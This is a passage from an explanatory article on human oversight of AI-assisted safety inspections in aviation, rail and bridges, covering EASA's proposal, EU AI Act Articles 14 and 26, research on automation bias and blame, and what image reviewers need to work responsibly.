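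The paper warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. EASA wants people to have a workable role, with suitable training, clear responsibility, and the means to override the system and recover from its errors. It suggests that regulators ask whether that role is realistic both in normal operation and when things go wrong.

EASA's test for when a tool needs formal qualification is more useful to an airline. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If the company relies on the output in safety work without that check, the tool should have a qualification that matches the risk.

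By that test, software that helps Delta's staff move through photographs might not need qualification if they still examine every one themselves. Software that discards the "easy" half would need it, because nobody verifies what it discards. A reviewer who looks only at flagged images doesn't fully verify the output either, and one who sees the box the software has drawn before forming an opinion isn't very independent.

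### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its main safety requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The design must also enable people to remain aware of automation bias, though experiments suggest that awareness alone does little to prevent it.

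Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organization must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears dangerous, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The two articles put duties on both the maker and the organization using the system, so neither can leave everything to the person overseeing it.

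Neither article's requirements apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer.

| | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including some used in critical infrastructure | Requirements apply from December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | Requirements apply from August 2, 2028 |
| Aviation and rail products under their own EU safety laws | Requirements arrive through each industry's rules |
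| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal |

The first two dates come from Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry. The National Law Review warns against treating the postponement as a general pause, and some other parts of the Act are already in force.

The Act applies to aviation and rail mostly indirectly, by requiring the EU to take Article 14 and the related technical requirements into account when it writes safety rules for those industries. In its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), EASA expected this requirement to affect rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones, and it responded with NPA 2025-07. Article 26 is not among the requirements carried over, so an airline's duty to give reviewers enough authority and support will depend on the aviation rules.

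The Act can also treat similar inspections differently. Its list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not railways, so AI that looks for cracks in a highway bridge might come under both articles in December 2027, while the same software on a railroad bridge might not. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Paul Weiss, so the boundary may become clearer. A bridge owner can already give reviewers the authority and support that Article 26 describes.

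### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the operator of an automated system can take the blame for an accident, even though they may have had little control over what went wrong. She named this after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator instead protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators although an indicator light had misled them into thinking that an open valve was closed.

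A person who reviews images is badly exposed to this. In the joint bar example, the records would show who dismissed the crack in March, but probably not who decided how many images that person had to read in a day. Even without automation, Arkansas fired an inspector over the Memphis crack, though that inspector was not the only one who had missed it.

Elish's cases show that this happens but not how often, and investigators sometimes look beyond the nearest person. The NTSB attributed the misread images in the Honolulu engine failure mainly to poor training. But blaming the system for every miss is also risky, because a reviewer who clicks through images without looking then has nothing to fear, and careful colleagues may start to wonder why they bother.

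A fair rule would hold reviewers responsible for what they control. Reviewers commit misconduct if they mark images as read without opening them, but not if they miss some rare defects, which even experts do. If a reviewer's miss rate over many defects planted as tests is well above their colleagues', the employer should retrain them or move them to other work.

### Whether required oversight can work

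Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, raised a more basic problem in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect of them.

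Green also argued that requiring human oversight can do harm. It makes a faulty algorithm seem safe to adopt, because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes, and it lets the agency and the vendor shift responsibility to that person. Green proposed instead that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead.

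Inspections are easier to check than many of the decisions Green had in mind. A judge who follows a risk score and keeps someone in jail never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released, but a bridge owner can check an inspection by sending someone to clean the steel and test the weld. This makes it much easier to measure whether a reviewer helps, and to improve the review if not. The Swedish mammography trial also shows that skilled people with AI can outperform skilled people without it.

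Despite those results, a badly designed review can still fail. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. They conclude that people's role needs redesigning to put more emphasis on checking and oversight. Most of the experiments behind the finding on joint performance predate current AI systems, and the researchers say it may not hold for newer ones. If the AI is now better, a careless reviewer could do more harm by overruling it.

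Green's demand for evidence is the part of the proposal most worth adopting. A railroad should have to show how many real defects its reviewers wrongly dismiss before it cites human review as a reason to cut inspections. The US waiver doesn't require railroads to test how well their data reviewers perform.

### What a responsible reviewer needs

An employer can fairly hold reviewers responsible only for as much work as they can do properly. At 25 seconds an image, one person can read about 1,100 flags in a full day. If 2,000 arrive, the reviewer shouldn't have to speed up. The other 900 should stay in a queue that the manager can see and has to deal with, either by finding another reviewer or by restricting trains where severe readings are still unread.

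Reviewers also need the original images and measurements, including those from earlier runs over the same place. BMWED complains that without the full measurements, nobody outside the railroads can tell whether a defect was detectable when the machine passed. It also says some of Union Pacific's records show defects in places with no documented inspection. A reviewer who receives only a list of exceptions can't resolve problems like these either.

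The waiver leaves each railroad to decide who is competent to review the data. The railroad should choose people who have found the same kinds of defect in the field, test them on seeded defects, and keep them in practice with regular unaided inspections.

Someone who confirms a severe defect should be able to slow or stop trains without asking the manager whose trains would be delayed. Titus's amendment would give qualified track inspectors "sole authority" over train movements for repairs on closed track, but it would not give that power to reviewers at a desk. At an airline, the equivalent would be holding the aircraft until someone has looked at the damage. A bridge reviewer should be able, at any hour, to call the person who can close the lanes.

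That authority means little if using it can get someone fired. US law forbids railroads and their contractors to punish employees who report a hazardous condition in good faith. It also protects people responsible for inspecting track who refuse to authorize its use when they believe it is dangerous, though only in urgent cases and under strict conditions. It is less clear whether the second protection covers someone reviewing data at a desk, so the railroad should state in writing that it does. It should also keep train delays out of reviewers' performance ratings, since a reviewer who loses a bonus over a false alarm will hesitate the next time.

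Finally, the organization should keep a record of every dismissed flag, with the image, the score, the time and the reviewer's name. The waiver's monthly reports don't require this record, because a reading the reviewer rejects no longer counts as a defect. If a crack turns up later, the record will show whether it was visible in the image, which could either clear the reviewer or incriminate them. The AI Act's minimum of six months would be too short for many bridges, where the next hands-on inspection may be two years away. The owner should keep the record at least until someone has examined the same steel again.
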